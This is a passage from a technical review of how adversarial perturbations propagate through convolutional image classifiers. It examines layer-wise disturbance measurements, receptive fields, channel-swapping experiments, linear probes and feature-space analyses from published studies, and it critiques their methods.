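| attacked, through the autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |

The denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the denoiser, yet accuracy was far higher. The two denoised rows have almost the same error, 0.0150 and 0.0164, but accuracies of 75.3% and 13.8%, so the size of the remaining error cannot explain the failure.

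Liao and colleagues computed the relative disturbance at each layer, using L1 norms, and averaged the curves over 30 images. They had attacked the images with four steps of iterative FGSM against Inception v3 and two other networks at once. After denoising, the disturbance started well below that of the untreated attack but grew from layer to layer. At the top, it was close to that of the untreated attack and much larger than the disturbance from Gaussian noise. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect. A second denoiser, trained to restore the logits, left more pixel error than the attack itself, but the disturbance at the top was close to that from Gaussian noise.

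The curves come from one network, one strong attack and very few images. Liao and colleagues note in a footnote that their "white-box" attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. The attacks were therefore not designed to survive denoising.

The denoiser did help against attacks computed on a different network, Inception v4, cutting the pixel error from 0.0451 to 0.0181 and raising accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%. A plausible explanation is that the disturbance left after denoising was more effective at misleading Inception v3 when the attacker had used that network's own gradients.

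### A sudden jump in the last layer

Two years later, *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) examined the same question and reported curves of a very different shape. Yoon, Kim and Jang trained VGG-19, ResNet V2-50, SENet-154, Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201 on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, and recorded selected layers for 1,000 training images.

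The per-element distance stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and then rose sharply in the final fully connected layer, most of all in VGG-19. Cosine distance rose through the convolutional layers, steadily in three networks and with a dip in the other two, and then fell almost to zero at the logits. ResNet V2-50 was the exception, since its per-element distance was comparatively small at the end and its cosine distance did not fall.

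Part of the leap at the logits comes from dividing the distance by n, the number of values. In DenseNet-201, the last point that Yoon and colleagues recorded before the 200 logits has 1,920 feature maps of 4×4 values, or 30,720 numbers. Even if the typical change per value were the same at both points, this division would make the distance about 12 times larger at the logits. Also, all the earlier recording points come after a ReLU, but the logits do not.

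Yoon and colleagues tested whether the fully connected layer was the cause. They replaced it in DenseNet-201 with a convolution that spans the whole 4×4 map. The curves hardly changed, which is unsurprising because both versions compute weighted sums over the whole map. They then kept the fully connected layer and followed it with a PReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. This lowered the per-element distance at the output and raised the cosine distance, much as in ResNet V2-50.

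Yet the modified network was about as easy to fool. Under the stronger of two iterative attacks, DenseNet-201 classified 38.9% of the images correctly before the change and 38.3% after it, so two networks can have opposite curves at the output and nearly the same accuracy under attack. A large offset shared by all the logits would explain the original pattern. Such an offset makes cosine distance less sensitive to changes, as in the cat example, and a PReLU would shrink it if it were negative.

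The attacks also differ from those of Liao and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues computed every gradient on a ResNet-18, which is not among the five networks, so all their results describe transfer attacks. Many of these attacks failed to change the label. Under the momentum attack, all five networks still classified at least 93% of the images correctly, so that average mostly describes failed attacks. The two strongest attacks lowered accuracy to between 28% and 41%, and their curves rose higher at the end.

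Denoising helped here, as it had with Liao and colleagues' transferred images. Against the stronger iterative attack, one denoiser reduced the mean squared pixel error on the training images from 4.22 to 1.63, and VGG-19's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 48.2%. But in three of the networks, the distance at the last layer shrank only a little.

### Attack and noise of equal size

Comparing an attack with random noise in the same layers avoids much of the difficulty of normalisation, because a layer's size and scale affect both disturbances. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, using a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked images with FGSM, scaled random noise to the same magnitude, and plotted both disturbances after each residual block for ten images. They corrected for the number of activations but not for the strength of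 the signal.

The network has three stages of 18 blocks. In the first two stages, the disturbances from the attack and from noise both mostly grew, and the attack's grew faster. In the third stage, the noise disturbance shrank, while the attack's rose sharply near the end.

This late rise occurs because the disturbance lines up with the direction that the last block stretches most. Rothauge and colleagues measured how much of the disturbance lay along each singular direction of the blocks' Jacobians. It pointed much more closely along the most stretched direction in the last block than in earlier blocks, while random noise showed no such alignment. The disturbance grows late even though the third stage has fewer directions in which it can grow. Most of the Jacobians' singular values are 1, as one might expect from the skip connections, and fewer exceed 1 in the third stage than in earlier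 stages. The two-layer example works in the same way, but here the effect appears in a trained network.

### Ordinary and adversarial training compared

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, measured the relative disturbance with L2 norms and called it the perturbation-to-signal ratio. They attacked small VGG and ResNet models on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. They computed the ratio for every image after each convolutional layer, both for a network with ordinary training and for one with adversarial training.

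In the ordinary network, the disturbance "blows up as it flows through the layers", while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two networks grew quickly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. Bakiskan and colleagues took this as support for their retraining experiments, in which the early layers contributed more to robustness.

The graph's scale matters for that reading. It shows the average ratios in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so equal distances on the graph stand for equal factors. For example, if the relative disturbance at an early layer is 10% in the ordinary network and 5% in the robust one, the gap is 6 decibels. If the figures near the output are 100% and 40%, the gap has grown by only 2 decibels, but it has gone from 5 percentage points to 60. The disturbance can therefore rise a lot in late layers while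 the gap in decibels widens slowly. The curves show where the two kinds of training differ most in relative gain, which is not necessarily where the disturbance grows most.

Each training experiment was run only once, so small bumps in the curves may be chance. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which shows noisy-looking feature maps from the middle of an attacked ResNet-50, warns that noise levels are hard to compare when the architecture or the training method changes. Dividing the noise by the signal removes differences in overall scale, but not others, such as a large constant part in one network's activations.

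Still, by other measures, adversarial training reduces the disturbance in the hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues found smaller changes in individual feature maps. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares whole representations and reports that those of clean and attacked images differ markedly after ordinary training but stay similar after adversarial training. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) measures the relative change in each layer of a ResNet-18 from one attack step to the next, which was also markedly smaller in the robust network.

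### One large step, in different places

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest recent comparison, covering four networks on each of three image collections. To detect attacks by their path through the network, it divides each network into seven or eight steps, from the pixels to the logits, and measures the mean squared change at the start and end of each step. The growth at a step is the change at its end divided by the change at its start, apart from a small constant that keeps the division stable.

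To decide what counts as unusual growth, they ran the same measurement on harmless changes: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They set a limit for each step at the average growth plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of the attacked images and 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the sum of all the growth factors, but its position varied:

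| Images | Networks | Share of the largest step | Most frequent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 90%, 76% | last features to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 67%, 63% | last features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 60%, 51% | third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 80%, 78% | fourth to fifth convolutional stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 76%, 71% | third to fourth residual stage |
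| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 53%, 78% | pixels to first convolutional stage |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. In all four networks, switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 moved the largest step from the logits to the last convolutional stage, so the architecture alone does not determine where the largest step occurs.

Even moderate growth at one step can produce a 70% share. If seven of a network's eight steps leave the mean squared change as it was, the remaining step needs a growth factor of about 16 to reach that share, which means the typical change per value grows about fourfold (the square root of 16). The measure also doesn't account for the strength of the signal. In the invented network above, the growth factors would be about 6 and 2,500, so nearly all the measured growth would be at the logits, even though the relative disturbance grows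 fivefold at each step. The result for VGG on ImageNet has a similar weakness, because the growth from pixels to the first stage depends on the scale of the pixels.

The limits are stronger evidence than the shares, because a layer that enlarges everything also raises the limit for that layer. But they are an imperfect control, because flipping a photograph changes most pixels far more than an attack at 8/255 does, and a change that starts out large has less room to grow.

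The share of images on which an attack exceeded a limit also varied with the type of attack. It was 99.9% for PGD, 93.9% for FGSM, 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for Carlini-Wagner. One likely reason PGD's share was higher than Carlini-Wagner's is that PGD with cross-entropy keeps raising the loss after the label is already wrong, while the Carlini-Wagner loss, with κ = 0, gives no reward for going further. An attack that stops near the decision boundary can succeed with less growth in the disturbance. Yun and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis that depends on the setting.

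### How much of "progressive amplification" remains

Part of the difference between the attack and noise curves at the logits follows from the attack's success. To make the label wrong, an attack must move the logits by more than the clean margin divided by √2, whatever happens in the earlier layers, while there is no such minimum for noise that leaves the label unchanged. Comparing the two at the logits is therefore little help in finding where the disturbance grew.

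The lower layers are more informative, and the evidence for amplification there is good but uneven. Liao and colleagues found that the relative disturbance rose through the layers of Inception v3, and Bakiskan and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. The number of values in a layer cannot explain either result, because both studies divide the disturbance by the clean signal. In ResNet-110, noise shrank in the same stage where the disturbance from the attack grew sharply, so a change of scale cannot explain that growth. Yoon and colleagues' flat curves are consistent with these results, because dividing by n can flatten a steady rise.

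There is much weaker evidence that the disturbance grows steadily through every layer. In ResNet-110, much of the growth came near the end of the network, and in Yun and colleagues' networks, the step with the most growth depended on the images. "Progressive amplification" describes Liao and colleagues' curves well enough, but the pattern does not hold for convolutional networks in general.

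## How do altered feature maps add up to one wrong label for the whole image?

The relative disturbance curves give one number per layer, but the label also depends on which of the layer's feature maps (its channels) change, and where in each map. The network's last layers combine all these changes into one logit per class.

### How far one changed pixel can reach

A single pixel can affect a patch of each feature map, and each 3×3 layer widens that patch by one position on every side. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filters two positions at a time. This halves the width of the map but shrinks the patch by less than half, so the patch covers a larger share of the map. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, call this patch the projective field.

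The receptive field is the reverse, the square of pixels that can affect one value in a later layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

where k_l is the width of the filters in layer l and s_l is their stride. A stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds. The table follows a pixel near the centre of a 32×32 image through an invented network with 3×3 filters:

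| Layer | Stride | Size of map | Patch the pixel can affect | Share of map | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32×32 | 3×3 | 0.9% | 3×3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32×32 | 5×5 | 2.4% | 5×5 |
| 3 | 1 | 32×32 | 7×7 | 4.8% | 7×7 |
| 4 | 2 | 16×16 | 5×5 | 9.8% | 9×9 |
| 5 | 1 | 16×16 | 7×7 | 19.1% | 13×13 |
| 6 | 2 | 8×8 | 5×5 | 39.1% | 17×17 |
| 7 | 1 | 8×8 | 7×7 | 76.6% | 25×25 |
| 8 | 1 | 8×8 | 8×8 | 100% | 33×33 |

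By the eighth layer, the pixel can affect the whole map. In the ImageNet networks that Araujo and colleagues measured, a value in the last feature map has a receptive field 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,507 in ResNet-152. In both ResNets, each value in that map can depend on the entire 224-pixel crop.

Any pixel within these widths can have an effect, but most of the effect comes from the pixels in the middle. Along a single row, there are seven routes through three 3-wide layers from a pixel to the position directly above it, but only one to the position three steps to the side. In two dimensions, the ratio between the center and a corner is 49 to 1. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence approaches a bell curve as the number of layers grows. If all the weights are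 equal, its standard deviation after n layers of 3×3 filters is √(2n/3). That is 2.3 positions after 8 layers, where the farthest reach is 8, and 4.6 after 32 layers, where the farthest reach is 32. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) similarly describes the spread of a single pixel as diffusion.

The pattern roughly holds in trained networks, although their weights aren't equal. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a 74-pixel-wide receptive field on CIFAR-10, using no pooling or strides. Training widened the area that noticeably influenced the central output, but that area still did not fill the 32×32 image.

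### A one-pixel attack, map by map

*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) traced a one-pixel change through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The attack can give the pixel any colour and uses no gradients. It searches by differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate pixels and colours, combines them into new candidates, and retains those that most lower the score of the correct class.

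For each layer, Vargas and Su made a "propagation map" by subtracting the attacked feature maps from the clean ones and keeping the largest difference across channels at each position. In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and eventually strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. It grew in some layers and faded a little in others. When they averaged over the channels instead, the strength of the difference stayed about the same from layer to layer, so some of the apparent growth comes from picking the most affected channel at each position.

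A disturbance can spread strongly through the layers without changing the label. Of 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded, and the average difference at each layer was nearly the same in successful and failed attacks. In one failed attack, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it spread as strongly as in the successful case, and the network's confidence in the correct class fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. A propagation map therefore shows where a change went, but not whether the change at any particular place caused the error.

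Vargas and Su also moved each successful change to a different pixel. The change still fooled the ResNet in 31.3% of cases when the new pixel was adjacent to the original, but in only 3.1% when they chose it at random. They conclude that the weak spot is a receptive field rather than a single pixel. Two pixels side by side do share six of their nine 3×3 windows in the first layer, but they also usually belong to the same part of the object, which could explain the result equally well.

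### When every pixel changes

FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget change nearly every pixel, so they disturb nearly every position in the first layer at once, without needing this kind of spread. Later layers then combine changes from many positions.

Some regions of an image contribute more to the wrong label than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided attacked ImageNet photographs into squares of 13×13 pixels. They removed the perturbation from one square at a time and recorded how much the correct class's logit rose and the target class's logit fell. The perturbation in some squares had mainly lowered the correct logit, in others it had mainly raised the target logit, and in some it had done both. In a photograph of a Japanese spaniel that an attack caused the network to label "bullfrog", the squares where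 the perturbation lowered the correct logit lay on the dog's face.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, squares with larger perturbations tended to matter more. This relationship was weaker under iterative FGSM, which changes every pixel regardless of how much it matters. The size of a sign-based perturbation in one part of the image therefore doesn't reliably show how much effect it has.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, did the reverse, pasting small squares of an attacked image into the clean one. For a cat image that the attack had caused the network to label "dog", the squares with the most effect were around the face and feet. Both experiments test causation, because the researchers changed one region and ran the network again. But they measured each region's effect with the other regions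 all attacked or all clean, and the combined effect of several regions may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

At the edges of an image, the filters overlap the padding, the border of zeros that most networks add around each map. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, averaged the perturbations of successful attacks on ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. L2 attacks concentrated on the centre of the image. L∞ attacks at 8/255 covered the image fairly evenly except in the outermost pixels, where the perturbations from Auto-PGD were stronger and those from Square Attack were weaker.

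Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the anomalies to padding, because receptive fields at the edge extend into the padded border. Similar anomalies appeared when they filled the border with copied or mirrored pixels instead of zeros, so the zeros themselves are probably not the cause. Adversarial training removed most of the anomalies under L∞ attacks.

### Responses where the clean image has none

A disturbance can push the input of a ReLU above zero, which creates a response where the feature map was zero for the clean image, or below zero, which erases a response.

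*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* shows stray responses of this kind in the middle of a ResNet-50, after a PGD attack with a budget of 16 on the 256-level scale. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, one feature map responds mainly to informative parts of the image. For the attacked photograph, which the network labels "space heater", the same map also responds across irrelevant regions. In the paper, Xie and colleagues argue that such responses can overwhelm the genuine ones, and they design denoising blocks to reduce them. The pictures illustrate this idea, but testing it would require erasing the stray responses in the same network and checking whether the correct label came back.

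In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Cao, Liu and colleagues traced individual errors through a ResNet-101. For each image, their software looks for a small set of feature maps that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. An expert on adversarial attacks compared these sets for a photograph of a panda, an attacked version that the network classified as a guenon monkey, and a normal photograph of a guenon.

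The expert found two chains of errors:

- A map that normally responds to black-and-white edges did not respond to the outline of the panda's ear. In a later layer, a map for round black shapes, such as a panda's ears or eyes, then failed to respond to the ear.
- A map for animal eyes responded to a small patch in the top right corner of the attacked image. A map for monkey faces in a later layer then responded to the same area.

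The first chain removed evidence for "panda" and the second added evidence for "guenon". The expert also traced a cannon that the network classified as a racket. In that image, the network stopped responding to the cannon's wheel, while streaks on the ground activated a feature map for racket nets.

These examples are also illustrations. The expert chose two photographs from a set of 1,000, judged by eye what each map responds to, and did not restore the edge response to see whether "panda" returned. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of maps can preserve the same prediction equally well. They also ran a broader test on images from 100 classes, comparing each attacked image with normal images of the wrong class. When they used the most similar image of the wrong class, the attacked image's set of maps shifted steadily from the original image's set towards that image's set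 over the last eight layers in only 4.2% of cases. This criterion is strict, since a single layer out of order fails it, but the panda example may be unusual.

### Swapping single channels

In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) tested whether particular channels cause errors. They passed a clean image and its attacked version through the first convolutional layer. Then they replaced chosen channels of the clean output with the same channels from the attacked output and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. They used only images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

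Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-20, has 16 channels in its first layer. With Auto-PGD at 8/255, swapping the single most harmful channel lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Swapping the worst three lowered it by 98 points, although most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, they tested an EfficientNetV2 with 32 channels in its first layer, and swapping some sets of four lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that only distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s was harder to disrupt, with serious errors beginning when they swapped almost half of its 16 channels.

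Three separate effects of at most 19 points each would add up to no more than 57 points, so they don't account for the jump to 98. A threshold could explain it. If the margin is 2 and swapping each of three channels lowers it by 0.8, then swapping one leaves 1.2 and swapping two leaves 0.4, so the label stays correct. Swapping all three gives −0.4 and a wrong label.

The number of channels needed also depends on the attack. With the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, accuracy collapsed only when Coppola and Lee swapped almost all 16 channels. Both attacks search for a small perturbation that is just enough to change the label, so leaving out part of it probably restores the correct label. Still, the channels that moved the logits most were largely the same for all three attacks.

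This causal test shows that a few attacked channels can be enough to cause an error. But a mixture of clean and attacked channels may be unlike anything a real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use. Some of the 98-point drop may therefore come from the mixing itself.

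An experiment without any attack also suggests that particular classes depend heavily on small groups of channels. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) removed 2% of a ResNet-50's channels, chosen for their effect on the class "black widow". Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

Coppola and Lee then found that the channels ranked as more vulnerable tended to have filters with a larger L2 norm, meaning larger weights overall. They explain this by saying that larger weights amplify pixel changes more. But the link between norm and vulnerability is only a correlation, because they did not vary a filter's norm to test its effect. In a standard ResNet, batch normalisation also cancels the scale of each filter, so large weights alone cannot explain a channel's vulnerability. The norm may instead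 reflect how strongly later layers depend on the channel.

### From channel averages to the margin

In a ResNet, the last step is simple enough to calculate exactly. Global average pooling reduces each channel k of the final feature map to its average a_k, and the linear layer computes the logit of class c as

z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · a_k

where w_ck is the weight of channel k for class c and b_c is a constant. Let y be the correct class and j a wrong one. Subtracting their logits gives the lead of y over j, and comparing the attacked image with the clean one removes the constants:

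change in lead = Σ_k (w_yk − w_jk) · Δa_k

Here Δa_k is the change in the channel's average. The label becomes wrong as soon as the lead over any class falls below zero.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels at this point. Suppose each weight difference is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attack shifts every average by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the lead. Each channel lowers the lead by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 2,048 × 0.0005, or about 1.02. Shifts of 0.02 would lower it by about 2.05, enough to overturn the cat photograph's lead of 2. As with the pixels of a linear classifier, the total depends on the signs of the shifts. Shifts of 0.01 with random signs would typically change the lead by only about 0.02.

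The formula also shows how a large disturbance can do less harm than a small one. If each clean average is 0.4, the harmful shifts of 0.01 are a relative disturbance of only 2.5%. If half the weight differences are +0.05 and half are −0.05, raising every average by 0.1 is a relative disturbance of 25%, but it does not change the lead.

Pooling also discards the position of a change. A 7×7 final map has 49 positions, so raising one of them by 0.49 changes the average as much as raising all of them by 0.01. Increases and decreases within one map cancel out in the average, which may partly explain why some of Vargas and Su's failed attacks spread widely without changing the label.

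Grouping the same sum by position gives what researchers call a class activation map:

M_c(p) = Σ_k w_ck · h_k(p)

where h_k(p) is the value of channel k at position p. The logit of class c is the average of this map plus b_c, so the map shows how much each part of the image adds to the class. Xu and colleagues compared these maps for a badger that the Carlini-Wagner attack had turned into a "computer". The attack weakened the map for "badger" where it had been strongest, and strengthened the map for "computer".

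In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the channel averages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, sorting its 512 channels by their weight for the correct class. Clean images mainly activated channels with positive weights. Images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, which lowered accuracy to 0%, tended to activate channels with negative weights. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept 46.6% accuracy under attack, clean and attacked images produced much more similar patterns. However, around 150 channels near the negative end still responded far more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones.

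A rise in a channel with a negative weight for the correct class must lower that class's logit, so this step needs no separate causal test. The effect on the correct class's lead over another class also depends on the other class's weight. If a channel's weight is −0.02 for "cat" and −0.05 for "dog", a rise in that channel lowers both logits but increases the cat's lead over the dog.

The attack can lower a channel's average only to zero, because the final maps come after a ReLU, but the average has no upper limit in the formula. A channel that is almost inactive on the clean image can therefore contribute to the wrong label only by becoming active.

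In their visual analysis, Li and colleagues multiplied each channel's average activation by its weight for an image of a plane that a ResNet-18 classified as a car after an attack. Channel 476, which responds to the wheels of planes, contributed strongly on the clean image and almost nothing on the attacked one. Channel 214, which responds to the wheels of cars, contributed almost nothing on the clean image and strongly on the attacked one. The network still responded to the plane's wheels after the attack, but through a channel that counts towards "car". The contributions are exact, but the descriptions of what each channel responds to come from looking at example images.

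Each channel has a weight for every class, so an attack aimed at one class usually changes the logits of other classes too. In one of the compressed vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues tested, an attack that made the model label a truck as a "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". These side effects change the label only if one of the other logits becomes the highest.

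The original VGG networks have no global average pooling. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each of the 25,088 values in the final 7×7 maps, so the same change can help the correct class at one position and harm it at another. The formula for the lead still holds at VGG's last layer, with that layer's 4,096 inputs in place of the channel averages.

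## At which layer does the wrong class appear?

A logit can be calculated as a weighted sum over channels only at the last layer, because the channels of earlier layers have no weights for "cat" or "dog". To find out what class information an earlier layer holds, researchers either train an extra classifier on its activations or compare the activations with those of clean images. The two approaches seem to disagree. In one very deep network, the extra classifiers still predicted the original class until near the end of the network. In another network, the features of attacked images already looked abnormal after the first block.

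### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the usual extra classifier, the linear probe. The tester keeps the network's weights fixed, runs the training images through it and writes one layer's activations as a single long list h. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from that list:

z = A h + c

Here A has one row of weights per class, and c has one constant per class. The probe predicts the class with the largest entry in z. Each layer gets its own probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes Alain and Bengio's result that, on clean images, the classes become easier for these probes to separate as depth increases.

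A probe's high accuracy shows that some weighted sum of the activations separates the classes, but not that the network uses that sum. The layers after the probed one also form a classifier, which takes the same list h as input but has different weights. If an attack changes the final label, these later layers misclassify the attacked activations, so the activations already determine the error, however early the layer is. If the probe still classifies them correctly, this shows only that the attack fooled the later layers without fooling the probe, just as an adversarial example made on one network can fail on another.

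Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because a layer may encode the class in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) added a hidden layer of 512 units to its probes and tested them on images that differ from the training data. At one layer of a CIFAR-100 network, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 34.1%.

Accuracy also depends on the probe's capacity, and researchers disagree about how to correct for this. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability*, which reconstructs parts of the image instead of predicting the class, repeats its measurements on a network with random weights. The problem is smaller when the same probe processes both clean and attacked images, because any drop in accuracy must then come from differences in the activations.

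### Probes on a ResNet-152

When an attack makes a network label a picture of a car "tortoise", the hidden layers might respond as they do to a tortoise or as they do to a car. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) investigated this in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, using a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They trained a probe for each layer with one pass through the training images, and made 128 attacks on the final output, each aimed at a particular wrong class, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

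On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was slightly lower at most layers and fell sharply only in the last few. The average probability of the target class also stayed low until the last few layers. With 128 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 4 percentage points, so a small dip at a single layer could be due to chance, but the difference between the last few layers and the rest is much larger than that.

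The late rise fits the ResNet-110 that Rothauge and colleagues measured, where the disturbance from an attack grew sharply near the end. But the high dimension of the early layers would be enough to keep many of the earlier probes' predictions from changing. If the images enter at 224×224 pixels, as in the paper's other experiments with this type of network, the first residual stage outputs 802,816 numbers. The attacker targets the final output and ignores the probe, so there is no reason to expect the disturbance to align with the probe's weights. A disturbance in a direction unrelated to those weights would typically have a cosine of only about 1/√802,816, or 0.001, with any row of them. Even a disturbance as long as the clean activations would then hardly change the probe's prediction.

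The title of a workshop version of the work, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, is too strong. The probes failed at several late layers, and a correct probe doesn't show that the layer's activations are harmless. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that combines the layers' predictions, but adaptive attacks cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

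### A weaker effect in smaller networks

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a partial replication in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, using a simpler way of finding the class. For each class and residual block, they averaged the activations of all training images of that class and scaled the average to length 1 to get a centre. At each block, they gave a test image the class whose centre had the highest cosine similarity to its activations. They attacked a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255.

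At the output, both networks classified about 5% of the attacked images correctly. In the ResNet-20, the second, third and fourth blocks each gave the correct class for more than 35%. Sun and colleagues then combined these blocks by majority vote, using the network's ordinary output for any image that did not look attacked:

| Blocks that vote | ResNet-20, attacked images | ResNet-18, attacked images |
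|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| 2 and 4 | 36.3% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4 | 43.0% | 45.1% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 44.2% | 46.1% |

So the hidden layers of these networks also retain the original class after the attack, but for fewer than half of the images. These figures may be slightly too high, because Sun and colleagues chose the blocks by their accuracy on attacked images. The attack was also not designed to move the activations away from the correct centre.

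The class also became harder to recover much earlier than in the ResNet-152. The useful blocks are in the first half of both smaller networks, which have nine and eight blocks, and the ResNet-20's activations moved rapidly away from the correct class after the middle blocks. A ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, so "the last few layers" may be a small fraction of a very deep network but a large part of a shallow one. The results also depend on the method. A class centre uses only averages, whereas a trained probe can find the combination of activations that best separates the classes, so using class centres would produce some errors in the early blocks even on clean images.

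### Heat maps of VGG-16

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) used Grad-CAM to look for the vulnerable layers of a VGG-16. Grad-CAM is related to the class activation map and works at any convolutional layer. It weights the feature maps by gradients from the output to produce a heat map of the areas that support a class. For each layer, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the heat maps of the clean and the attacked image. They repeated the comparison using Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the attack.

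Similarity was lower under attack than under noise, and it generally fell with depth. It was especially low at the first convolutional layers of blocks 4 and 5, which are the 8th and 11th of the network's 13 convolutional layers. Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that these two layers are more susceptible to attacks.

There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. A heat map at a middle layer depends on gradients that have passed back through every later layer. If the map is computed for whichever class the network predicts, a change of label at the output can alter the heat maps at every layer, even where the activations have hardly changed. The attack tool, DLFuzz, also maximizes the number of activated units while searching for a wrong label, so some of the deviation comes from that second objective. It found adversarial examples for only 48% of the images.

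Renkhoff and colleagues call a layer "compromised" if its heat map deviates by more than the median deviation under Gaussian noise, so half of the noisy images also compromise the layer. The rates they report for attacks range from about 40% to 80%, and the lowest is no higher than the 50% for noise. Some adversarial examples compromised no layer but still changed the label.

The effect of attack strength is also odd. Perturbations scaled to a quarter of their size made the heat maps deviate about as much as perturbations scaled to two or four times their size, whereas a measure of damage should depend on attack strength. The heat maps are therefore weak evidence that blocks 4 and 5 cause the errors, though the general increase in deviation with depth is compatible with the probe results.

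### Abnormal activations that still carry the class

The strongest apparent evidence against a late failure comes from *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021). They compared whole collections of activations from a ResNet-50 instead of predicting a class. After each of the network's four residual stages, which they call blocks, they took 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images, each vector holding the values of all channels at a random position in the feature maps. They then used t-SNE, which plots long vectors as points on a plane and is designed to keep near neighbours together.

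The clouds of points for clean and attacked images differed substantially after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth, even though many of the vectors must have come from the background of the pictures. The results were similar with two other ways of plotting the vectors, and on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacks produce combinations of features that normal images don't have, rather than imitating the features of another class. They connect this with their retraining experiments, from which they trace the weakness to the early layers.

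t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so a wide gap in these plots may be a modest one in the network. A difference after the first block is still plausible, because the attack changes nearly every pixel.

The result does not contradict the probes. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, with clean cats near (5, 0) and clean dogs near (−5, 0), each with a spread of about 1. A probe trained on these images uses the first number and answers "cat" when it is positive. The later layers instead compute

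first number − 0.6 × second number

which works nearly as well on clean images, because the second number is always close to zero. An attack moves a cat from (5, 0) to (4, 10). No clean image lies near that point, so the activations are clearly abnormal. The probe's score is 4, which still means "cat". The network's own score is 4 − 6 = −2, which means "dog".

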